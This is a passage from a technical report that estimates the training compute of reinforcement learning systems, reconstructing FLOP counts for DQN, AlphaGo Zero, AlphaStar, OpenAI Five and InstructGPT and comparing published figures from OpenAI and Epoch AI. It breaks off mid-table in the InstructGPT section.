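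Many developers use the same chips for rollouts and updates, switching between the two at every step. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much chip-time this wastes when the whole cluster waits for the last answer before the update. Chips sat idle for 13% to 30% of the chip-time, and another 2.5% to 10% was lost because some chips had too few answers left to work efficiently. Switching took at most 3.6%. The cluster reached 57% to 83% of the best throughput possible for the task, but those percentages can't go into the chip-time formula because they compare the run with ideal scheduling, under which generation would still use only part of the chips' arithmetic speed.

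Other developers run generation and updating at the same time on separate chips. The updating chips may then sit idle instead. In one of the main reinforcement learning runs in *Olmo 3*, an average step lasted 1,000 seconds, and the update took only 125. The generating chips may also be idle some of the time. When Gholipour and colleagues let the model train on rollouts up to two steps old, the share of rollout time their generating chips spent idle rose from 17% to 27%.

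### Which chips and which hours

A published utilisation figure for reinforcement learning may cover only part of the work. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that the figure from VERL, a widely used training program, covers policy updates but not rollouts or the reference model. *ThunderSync* (2026) also counts only the operations in the updates, but divides them by the peak capacity of the updating chips over the whole step, including time spent waiting. If chips ran at 40% of peak capacity during a 125-second update in a 1,000-second step, VERL would report 40% and the *ThunderSync* definition would give 5%.

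Either figure gives the right compute for the updates when multiplied by the time it covers. Multiplying VERL's 40% by the full 1,000 seconds would make the estimate eight times too high. An estimator can then use operation counts to add the compute for the rollouts and a reference model. If the policy learns once from every token it generates, the update takes 6 of the 10 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is the update's compute multiplied by 10/6. The multiplier would be larger if some rollouts were discarded, and smaller if the policy were updated more than once on the same tokens.

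Chip-time alone is not enough to tell whether Beam's reinforcement learning stage took more compute than its pretraining, because Reflection lists utilisation for pretraining and a later stage of text training but not for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, with about four to five chips generating text for every chip that updated the model. If all of them ran throughout, the stage took more than twice the chip-time of pretraining. At 1% utilisation, it would have taken 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the pretraining count. At 33%, it would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the pretraining count. The low end seems more plausible, since most of the chips were generating text.

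### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither the chips nor the size of the model and its data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute is known, with the score rising as compute increases. It then uses the model's score and the curve to estimate the model's compute. Epoch AI combines the results from many benchmarks and checks how robust the estimates are when it leaves some scores out.

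The estimate depends on which models the curve is fitted to. A developer with better methods or data can reach the same score with less compute, so for leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. If reinforcement learning raises a model's mathematics score with little extra compute, a curve fitted to models without such training will overestimate the model's compute.

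Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. A model whose compute was estimated from the curve will lie close to the curve whatever its real compute was. Adding many such models to a chart would make compute seem to predict scores better than it does. Epoch AI records in its database how it made each estimate, so researchers can filter these models out.

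## DQN: learning Atari games from stored experience

DQN, short for deep Q-network, takes in the last four frames of a game and outputs one number for each joystick action. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total reward still to come if the player takes that action, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

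DeepMind published two versions of DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first, which was trained on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015, described a larger version trained on 49 games. OpenAI's figure of 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP is for the 2013 version on one game.

### Playing, storing and updating

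After each action, the program stores a record of the screen before it, the action, the reward and the screen after it. The memory holds the latest million records. For an update, the program draws 32 of them at random and calculates a target for each:

target = reward + γ × highest Q-value for the next screen

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, which was 0.99 in the 2015 system. A forward pass on the earlier screen gives the network's current Q-value for the action, and a backward pass moves that value towards the target.

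This technique, experience replay, has two benefits. Successive frames of a game look much alike, so learning from records in random order is more efficient than learning from them in sequence. The program can also learn from the same record many times. In the 2013 paper's pseudocode, the program updates the network after every action, using 32 records drawn from memory, so the network learns from each record about 32 times on average before newer ones replace it. The 2015 system updates only after every fourth action, which lowers the average to eight.

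### OpenAI's count for the 2013 system

OpenAI counts three layers. The first has 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, so each is applied at 20 × 20 positions in an 84 × 84 image. The second has 32 filters of 4 × 4, each applied at 9 × 9 positions.

| Layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 20 × 20 × 3 × 16 × 8 × 8 | 1.23 million |
| Second convolution | 9 × 9 × 16 × 32 × 4 × 4 | 0.66 million |
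| Fully connected | 9 × 9 × 32 × 256 | 0.66 million |
| Total | | 2.55 million |

OpenAI rounds the total to 2.5 million. It then multiplies by two for FLOP, by three for the forward and backward passes, by 32 records per batch and by five million updates:

2.5 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 32 × 5 × 10^6 = 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

The published result is 2.3 × 10^15, and the unrounded layers give 2.45 × 10^15. The difference is too small to matter.

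### What the count gets wrong

The 3 in the first row should be a 4, because DQN converts the frames to grey and stacks four of them, which gives the input four channels. Three would be right for a single colour picture. OpenAI also leaves out the output layer, which is tiny even for a game with 18 possible actions.

A larger omission is the forward pass that evaluates the next screen. Every record in a batch needs this pass because the target depends on the network's Q-values for that screen, so learning from a record takes the equivalent of four forward passes instead of three. Some earlier designs included the action in the network's input, which required a separate pass for each possible action. With 18 actions, learning from a record would take the equivalent of 21 forward passes.

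Playing takes much less compute than updating the network. Choosing an action requires at most one forward pass (a random action requires none), while the update that follows takes the equivalent of 128.

One correction lowers the estimate, because the first layer can skip one of its two backward calculations. This saving is negligible in many networks, but not in DQN, whose first layer performs 55% of the operations in a forward pass.

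The reconstruction below applies the corrections one after another, assuming five million updates and one action per update.

| Correction | Change, 10^15 FLOP | Running total, 10^15 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published figure | | 2.30 |
| Undo the rounding | +0.15 | 2.45 |
| Four input channels instead of three | +0.39 | 2.85 |
| Output layer with 18 actions | +0.004 | 2.85 |
| Evaluate the next screen | +0.95 | 3.80 |
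| Choose the actions | +0.03 | 3.83 |
| Skip the unneeded first-layer calculation | −0.52 | 3.31 |

The corrected total is 1.4 times the published one, well within the factor of two to three that OpenAI aimed for. The difference is small partly because some of the errors cancel.

The number of updates adds more uncertainty than any of these corrections. OpenAI's figure of five million matches the paper's training curves, which run for 100 epochs of 50,000 updates each. But the paper also gives the length of training as 10 million frames, and the program repeats each chosen action over several frames. If the paper counted every emulator frame and each action lasted four frames, as in the 2015 system, there would be 2.5 million actions and as many updates. If it counted only the frames on which the program chose an action, there would be 10 million updates. The total could therefore be half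 or twice the reconstruction, although the training curves make five million updates the best guess.

### Rebuilding the 2015 figure

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reused the network from the *Nature* paper and list its layers and settings in full, which is enough for an operation count.

| Layer | Positions | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
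| 32 filters of 8 × 8 on 4 channels | 20 × 20 | 3.277 million |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4 on 32 channels | 9 × 9 | 2.654 million |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3 on 64 channels | 7 × 7 | 1.806 million |
| Fully connected, 3,136 to 512 | | 1.606 million |
| Output, 512 to 18 actions | | 0.009 million |
| Total | | 9.352 million |

A forward pass takes 18.7 million FLOP, about three times as much as in the 2013 network. The layers have about 1.7 million parameters, so the language-model rule of two FLOP per parameter would give 3.4 million FLOP, too low by a factor of 5.5.

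Training on one game lasts 50 million actions, or 200 million frames. The program updates the network after every fourth action, for a total of 12.5 million updates of 32 records each, or 400 million records. The next-screen pass now runs through a target network, a copy of the main network that the program refreshes every 10,000 actions to keep the targets steady. The copy is the same size as the main network, so the pass takes as much compute as before.

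| Operation | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Update the network (without the unneeded first-layer calculation) | 1.98 × 10^16 | 70% |
| Evaluate the next screen | 0.75 × 10^16 | 26% |
| Choose the actions | 0.09 × 10^16 | 3% |
| Total | 2.82 × 10^16 | |

The reconstructed total is 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP per game, or 3.3 × 10^-4 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's method, which counts only three forward passes per record, would give 2.2 × 10^16. The 2015 system therefore used eight or nine times as much compute per game as the 2013 one. Its network took about three times as much compute to run, and it made 2.5 times as many updates.

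OpenAI's method would also miss the extra compute used by Double DQN, a variant that van Hasselt and colleagues propose. DQN tends to overestimate Q-values because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. To reduce this error, Double DQN uses the main network to select the next action and the target network to evaluate it. This adds a forward pass per record and raises the total compute by about 26%, but counting three passes per record gives the same total for DQN and Double DQN.

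### What replay costs

The 2015 system draws eight stored experiences for every new action. Each draw takes four forward passes and choosing the action takes one, for a total of 33 passes per action. A version that learned from each action once would need about five. Replay therefore accounts for about 85% of the compute, assuming the number of frames stays the same.

That condition matters because the point of replay is to learn more from each frame. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list the extra memory and computation per action among replay's drawbacks. They replaced replay with many copies of the game running in parallel, which also keeps successive training examples from being too alike. Their best method beat the earlier Atari results in half the training time, on an ordinary multi-core processor instead of a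 GPU.

Researchers usually describe reuse by the replay ratio, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines as the number of updates per action. For the 2015 system it is 0.25. This number is easy to misread in a compute estimate because it leaves out the batch size. With batches of 32, the system still learns from each record eight times on average.

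Fedus and colleagues also varied this ratio when training Rainbow, a successor to DQN, on 14 games with a fixed number of updates and a memory of a million records. Median performance rose by 16.9% with ten times as much play per update and fell by 56.8% with a tenth as much. For the 2015 DQN network, ten times as much play would add only about 30% to the FLOP, but the emulator would have to produce two billion frames per game instead of 200 million.

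Later work has used both higher and lower ratios of updates to actions. Top agents now commonly make four or more updates per action, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025). With DQN's network and batch size, four updates per action would take about 16 times DQN's compute for the same amount of play. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports better results than Double DQN with half as many updates, one for every eight actions. The lower ratio did not help Double DQN, so it can't alone explain the gain.

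### Why chip time misleads for DQN

OpenAI checked many of its operation counts against chip time, but for DQN it lists only the count. An estimate from chip time would have been much higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained for about a week per game on a single GPU. If it was an NVIDIA K40, which Mnih and colleagues used to train DQN for their 2016 comparison, its peak was 4.2 TFLOP/s by OpenAI's figures. At the usual 33% utilisation, a week comes to 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, 30 times the operation count. The count would therefore imply actual utilisation of about 1.1%. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives 12 to 14 days for DQN on a single GPU, which would lower utilisation on a K40 to about 0.6%.

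*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) explains much of the waste. DQN alternates between taking four actions and performing one update. The CPU runs the game and the GPU runs the network, so one is always idle while the other works. The network's small size probably adds to the waste. At peak speed, a K40 could finish the forward pass for one screen in under five microseconds, so the fixed delays of sending work to the GPU are likely to take longer than the arithmetic.

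In their version, the GPU trains while the CPU plays, and eight copies of the game run at once. This cut the training time for one game on a GTX 1080 from 25 hours to 9, projected from shorter runs on Pong. The number of operations hardly changed, so someone who estimated compute from training time and assumed the same utilisation for both versions would wrongly conclude that the slower one used almost three times as much.

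Daley and Amato also found in preliminary tests that playing took longer than updating, although choosing actions accounts for only about 3% of the FLOP. Part of the playing time goes to the emulator, which neither OpenAI's count nor the reconstructions include. Including it would add very little to the FLOP. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software, it runs at up to 6,000 frames per second. At that speed, 200 million frames take 9.3 hours. A processor core performing 10^10 operations per second would perform 3.3 × 10^14 operations in that time, about 1% of the 2015 total, and few of them would be floating-point arithmetic.

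### One game or forty-nine

Each game had its own network, so a system's total is the one-game figure times the number of games. All the figures below are reconstructions.

| System | One game, FLOP | All games, FLOP | All games, petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, seven games | 3.3 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 0.00027 |
| 2015, 49 games | 2.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 0.016 |

Training on all seven games in 2013 took less compute than training on one game in 2015. The full 2015 set took about 600 times OpenAI's published figure for "DQN" and covered 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of play at normal speed. OpenAI set out to compare single trained networks, and the figure for one game is the right one for that purpose. But DeepMind needed all 49 runs to show its main result, that one method with fixed settings could learn many different games.

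Even training on all 49 games would not have been among the largest training runs of its time. OpenAI estimates that VGG, a 2014 image-recognition network, used 0.098 petaflop/s-days, six times the total for the 49 games. OpenAI's plot shows DQN's 2013 training on a single game, which used about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute.

DQN took less compute to train than AlexNet mainly because its network does much less computation per input. AlexNet performs 750 million multiply-adds per image, and DQN performs only 2.55 million per screen. DQN actually learned from more examples, with 160 million records, counting repeats, against AlexNet's 108 million images. Small grey frames and a few simple layers were enough for Atari, and DQN ran on one GPU that was idle much of the time.

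The choice of estimation method also widens the gap. OpenAI used chip time to estimate the compute of another image-recognition system from 2013, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets*. That system took 12 days on one GPU, which at 33% utilisation comes to 0.0062 petaflop/s-days, 230 times OpenAI's figure for DQN. The 2013 DQN took about 50 hours per game, at 30 minutes per epoch. On a GPU with a peak of 1.5 TFLOP/s, the same chip-time method would put DQN at 0.001 petaflop/s-days, about a sixth of the other system's figure.

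## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: the cost of self-play

DQN runs its network at most once to choose a joystick move, so playing takes about 3% of its compute. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, runs its network about 1,600 times before each move. It learned entirely from games against itself, and playing those games took hundreds of times as much compute as learning from them. An estimate for AlphaGo Zero therefore depends mostly on whether it includes the compute used to play the games. Published estimates range from 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^23.

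Two later systems, DeepMind's AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2, also learned largely by self-play but chose actions without searching ahead.

### How the search feeds the training

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

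To choose a move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have led to good positions and those that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on that position once, adds it to the tree and updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. After 1,600 simulations, the program picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.

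The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network then guides the next searches. Search still mattered a great deal at the end of training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than their opponent wins about 75% of the time.

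AlphaGo Zero's training runs three processes in parallel. The first generates self-play games with the best network so far. The second trains a network on batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and saves a new version every 1,000 batches. The third tests each new version in 400 games against the current best. The new version takes over self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them.

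### One evaluation of the network

A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points. The network's first layer applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 points to 17 input channels. After it come residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 filters on 256 channels. One such layer takes

361 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 213 million multiply-adds.

The detailed description of DeepMind's "20-block" and "40-block" networks lists 19 and 39 residual blocks after the first layer, so the counts below use those numbers.

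| Layers | 20-block network, million multiply-adds | 40-block network, million multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 14 | 14 |
| Residual blocks | 8,091 | 16,608 |
| Output layers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 8,106 | 16,623 |

One evaluation therefore takes 1.62 × 10^10 FLOP with the smaller network and 3.32 × 10^10 with the larger. For the larger network, the language-model rule of two FLOP per parameter would give an estimate about 360 times too low, because the network uses nearly all of its about 46 million parameters at every point on the board.

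### The three-day run and the 40-day run

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The smaller network trained for three days, on 4.9 million games and 700,000 batches. The larger one trained for 40 days, on 29 million games and 3.1 million batches. Silver and colleagues don't give the average length of a game, so the reconstruction assumes 200 moves. It also assumes 1,600 simulations per move in both runs. Self-play in the 40-day run then took

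29 × 10^6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 evaluations × 3.32 × 10^10 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

while the updates took

3.1 × 10^6 batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.32 × 10^10 ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

The longer run saved a version every 1,000 batches, or 3,100 versions in total. Each version played 400 test games, which makes 1.24 million games that are easy to overlook.

| Operation | Three-day run, FLOP | 40-day run, FLOP | Share of the 40-day run |
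|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 95.7% |
| Test games | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.1% |
| Updates | 7.0 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 100% |

In petaflop/s-days, the totals are about 310 and 3,700. Even testing the new versions took about 20 times as much compute as training them.

AlphaGo Zero used far more compute for self-play than for training because generating a position took 1,600 forward passes, while learning from it took the equivalent of three. In the 40-day run, the program played through 5.8 billion positions and sampled 6.3 billion for training, so it learned from each about once on average. DQN had the opposite pattern, using little compute to play and learning from each step repeatedly.

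The two runs also produced different results. The three-day version overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, and beat it 100–0 after 72. The 40-day version beat a stronger program, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. The estimate of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP applies to the 40-day run, and citing it for the 100–0 victory overstates the training compute by a factor of 12.

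Neither total covers the whole project. DeepMind tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. Adding the three-day run raises the 40-day total by 8%, but the compute used for the preliminary run and the tuning is unknown.

### Game length, resignations and reused searches

The estimate of self-play compute is proportional to the assumed average game length of 200 moves. For the 40-day run, an average of 150 moves would give 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 250 would give 3.9 × 10^23. Games are capped at 722 moves.

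Resignations lower the average game length. The program resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below a threshold, which it sets so that fewer than 5% of the games it resigns were still winnable. To measure that percentage, it plays 10% of games to the end without resigning. These full games can be long because the scoring rules used in training treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a player has to capture hopeless stones to get credit for them. If full games lasted 350 moves and the others 180, the average would be 197, and an estimate that assumed 350 moves for every game would overstate self-play compute by 78%.

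Reused searches are harder to account for. After each move, the program keeps the part of the tree below that move, with all its statistics, and discards the rest. If it then runs 1,600 new simulations, the reuse makes the search stronger without changing the operation count. If the 1,600 includes simulations kept from the previous search, the program needs fewer new ones. For example, if the chosen move had received half of the previous simulations, only 800 would be new, and the computation for self-play would halve. Silver and colleagues say they used 1,600 simulations to select each move, which fits the first reading better.

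Two smaller savings certainly exist, but nobody outside DeepMind can estimate their size. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, it does not need the network to evaluate the final position, because the rules determine the winner. The 40-day version also had a transposition table, which lets a search recognise a position already reached through a different order of moves. These savings suggest that the estimate of 3.2 × 10^23 is a little too high, if the assumed game length is right.

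### What the hardware can confirm

DeepMind lists 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers for the updates. It doesn't name the GPU model, but OpenAI gives a range of 5 to 10 TFLOP/s for GPUs in large projects from 2014 to 2016. At 33% utilisation, 64 such GPUs would perform between 3.6 × 10^20 and 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP in 40 days. The operation count for the updates, 6.3 × 10^20, falls inside that range. An estimate of the total training compute based only on these GPUs would miss 99.8% of it.

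TPUs, Google's own AI chips, played the games. DeepMind gives the number for a match, one machine with four TPUs, but not for training. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) works the number out from the speed of play. A move in self-play took about 0.4 seconds, so one machine could have played only 648,000 moves in three days, far too few for 4.9 million games. With 211 moves per game,

4.9 × 10^6 × 211 × 0.4 seconds / 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines,

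or 6,380 TPUs. At the cloud prices of March 2018, renting them for three days would have cost about $3 million. For the 40-day run, the same essay doubles the time per move and arrives at $35 million.

The 6,380 TPUs can't serve as independent evidence for the compute total. The calculation starts from the same number of games and nearly the same game length as the operation count, so an error in either would shift both results equally. Dividing one by the other cancels the games altogether and leaves only the speed of a single search. That speed can be checked. Running the smaller network 1,600 times in 0.4 seconds takes 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^13 for each of the four TPUs. Google's first-generation TPU had a peak of 92 × 10^12 operations per second on 8-bit integers. If DeepMind used that chip, utilisation was about 18%, which is believable. (The operations would then be integer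 arithmetic, which Epoch AI counts as FLOP for older systems.)

An 18% rate is far above the roughly 1% seen in text generation because AlphaGo Zero evaluates eight positions at a time and applies each filter at 361 points. A chip can therefore use a filter parameter for 2,888 multiply-adds after reading it once.

Applying the essay's method to the 40-day run, with 0.8 seconds per move, gives about 5,700 TPUs. This is close to the number for the three-day run, as we would expect if DeepMind used the same cluster for both. DeepMind could use so many chips at once because the games don't depend on one another. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the "most visible public example of massive algorithmic parallelism".

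### Published figures that differ 200-fold

The main finding of OpenAI's 2018 analysis was a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Multiplying OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet by 300,000 gives 1.4 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. The appendix includes calculations for many systems, but not for AlphaGo Zero.

The implied figure is a little under half the reconstruction, which is within the factor of two to three that OpenAI aimed for. Several things could explain the difference. Counting each multiply-add as one operation would lower the reconstruction to 1.6 × 10^23, as would assuming that the search reused half of its simulations. OpenAI may also have known the real game length, since it confirmed most of its figures with the developers.

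Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the reconstruction. Epoch AI's earlier report *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) named AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so Epoch AI has lowered its estimate for AlphaGo Zero by a factor of at least 150.

The new figure seems to count only the updates. With 40 residual blocks instead of 39, three passes over 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions take 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which matches the table exactly. The database's documentation supports this explanation. Epoch AI states there that its staff may calculate training compute from chip-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", and the second method leaves out self-play. A wrong guess about game length or utilisation couldn't produce a gap this large. Epoch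 AI gives a margin of a factor of 31 even for its least certain estimates.

Self-play can arguably be left out when comparing AlphaGo Zero's compute with AlexNet's. Estimates for AlexNet exclude the work of the people who labelled its training images by hand. Self-play and search supplied AlphaGo Zero's labels, so including them compares AlphaGo Zero's learning and labelling with AlexNet's learning alone. AlphaGo Zero's updates alone used about 1,300 times as much compute as AlexNet. With self-play and test games included, the reconstruction gives nearly 700,000 times. Learning can also be separated from self-play in practice. To compare network designs, DeepMind trained four networks on a fixed set of two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, without playing any new games for their training.

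Generating those two million self-play games also took compute. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on games between human players, which required no self-play. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training. The extra compute went into search, which produced better training data than the human games. An estimate of the compute used to create AlphaGo Zero therefore has to include self-play.

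The choice also affects trend lines, from which Epoch AI has sometimes excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers.

### Two open replications

Other developers later repeated the experiment and disclosed more about their hardware. Facebook's ELF OpenGo (2019) used a 20-block network and 1,600 simulations per move. Its developers released 20 million self-play games, which they had produced on about 2,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs in roughly two weeks. Two estimates are therefore possible:

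| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counting | 20 × 10^6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 × 1.62 × 10^10 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Chip time | 2,000 × 1.21 × 10^6 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.33 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Such close agreement is partly luck, since the game length and utilisation are both assumptions. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for the updates alone to account for this much hardware. The updates in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, which used a network of about the same size, would have taken 2,000 V100s only 14 minutes.

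KataGo, a Go program also from 2019, shows how much the compute used in self-play depends on the search settings. It surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 V100s. At 33% utilisation, that is at most 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP, a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's total. One way KataGo reduced compute was to run a full search for only about a quarter of moves and a much shorter one for the rest. The network learned to imitate only the fully searched moves, but the shorter searches let KataGo finish more games, which gave the network more results to learn from.

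Epoch AI lists KataGo at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while the chip-time estimate is nearly 90 times higher. If Epoch's figure included self-play, the GPUs would have run at about 0.4% of their peak, so this entry, too, probably covers only the updates.

### AlphaStar: cores, chips or boards

StarCraft II players control armies in real time, can't see most of what the opponent is doing and choose one of three races to play. DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one per race, learned to win, and nine exploiters learned to find weaknesses in either the main agents or the whole league. According to DeepMind's 2019 paper, each agent trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days.

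One outside estimate multiplies these numbers by a peak of 420 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 33%:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 3.80 × 10^6 seconds × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The compute estimate is uncertain mainly because people use "TPU" to mean a board, a chip or a core. The peak of 420 TFLOP/s is for a whole board, which has four chips with two cores each.

| Meaning of "32 TPUs" | Peak of one, TFLOP/s | AlphaStar's total, FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
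|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cores | 52.5 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 290 |
| 32 chips | 105 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 590 |
| 32 boards | 420 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2,300 |

A critic of the estimate argued that it had confused chips with boards and that the correct total was 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's later peak figure of 123 TFLOP/s per chip gives 5.9 × 10^22. But DeepMind's description of the set-up supports the original reading. For each agent, 16 TPU devices with eight cores each ran the network during games and a learner with 128 cores updated it, for a total of 256 cores, or 32 boards.

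The assumed utilisation is less certain. Half of the boards chose actions, and they probably used less of their capacity than the boards that computed updates. If the update boards ran at 33% and the others at 10%, the total would be 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which corresponds to 18% utilisation if the hardware is counted as boards. If it is counted as single chips with a peak of 105 TFLOP/s, the same total would require 72%, which is implausibly high for this kind of work.

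An older estimate for an earlier version of AlphaStar was 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which was too high because the estimator overcounted the agents being trained. DeepMind had announced that it ran the league for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent. The estimator assumed that all of the roughly 600 players in the league trained for the full 14 days. But the league grew by copying existing players, and the new copies kept learning while the old ones mostly became fixed opponents. If only twelve agents were learning at any one time, the total falls by a factor of 50, to 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

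Even with the right number of agents, "the compute of AlphaStar" could mean the compute for one agent, the three main agents, or all twelve. Each agent accounts for about 1.7 × 10^22 of the 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP total, so the three main agents account for a quarter. Counting only those three would leave out the compute used to train the opponents that exposed their weaknesses.

Comparing AlphaStar with AlphaGo Zero in Epoch AI's table is misleading because AlphaStar's figure appears to come from chip time and AlphaGo Zero's from updates. The table gives AlphaStar about 170 times as much compute. When both totals include self-play, AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 times as much compute as AlphaStar by the board estimate and about three times as much by Epoch AI's figure.

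### OpenAI Five: self-play without search

OpenAI Five, which controls a team of five heroes in Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI put its training compute up to that match at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. Epoch AI lists the same amount, rounded to 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The table lists 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much, for the program OpenAI built in 2017 to play a simpler one-against-one version of the game.

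OpenAI multiplied the operations in each update by the number of updates, so the 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five leave out the forward passes that played the games. The same method would leave out nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute. The omission matters much less for OpenAI Five, which runs its network once per decision. In the smaller Dota 2 experiments of Hilton and colleagues, acting took a quarter of the compute. If that share holds for OpenAI Five, including the games raises the total by a third, to about 1,030 petaflop/s-days or 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero's games took so much compute because of the search before every move, not because of self-play itself.

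OpenAI Five trained over ten months, during which the game received updates and the developers kept changing the network and its inputs. After each change, they transferred the trained parameters into the altered network instead of starting again. They later trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. This version, called Rerun, took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It used a fifth of the original's compute and won 98% of games against the original.

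OpenAI Five used more compute than Rerun mostly because OpenAI didn't know the final design in advance. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days is the better estimate of what a second team would need if it had OpenAI's code and settings. Transferring the parameters probably saved OpenAI compute. It made about 20 major changes during training, and a fresh run of Rerun's size after each would have taken about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used.

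## InstructGPT: the 60 petaflop/s-days of training on human feedback

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five started from random parameters, so reinforcement learning accounts for all of their training compute. InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, started from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model already trained to predict text. OpenAI estimates that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about the same as the reconstructed figure for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, and that the reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days. Most of those 60 seem to have gone into ordinary next-token training, which OpenAI mixed in to keep the model from losing other abilities.

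The GPT-3 figure follows the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

The calculation ignores attention, which adds at most 1.4% because GPT-3 is very wide (12,288 numbers per token) and was trained on texts of only 2,048 tokens.

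### From predicting text to following instructions

GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of doing what it asked. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more ideas for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this.

About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them in a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. For each pair of answers, training raised the score of the one the contractors preferred relative to the other.

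In the last stage, the model writes answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Four models take part:

| Model | Parameters | Role | FLOP per parameter per token |
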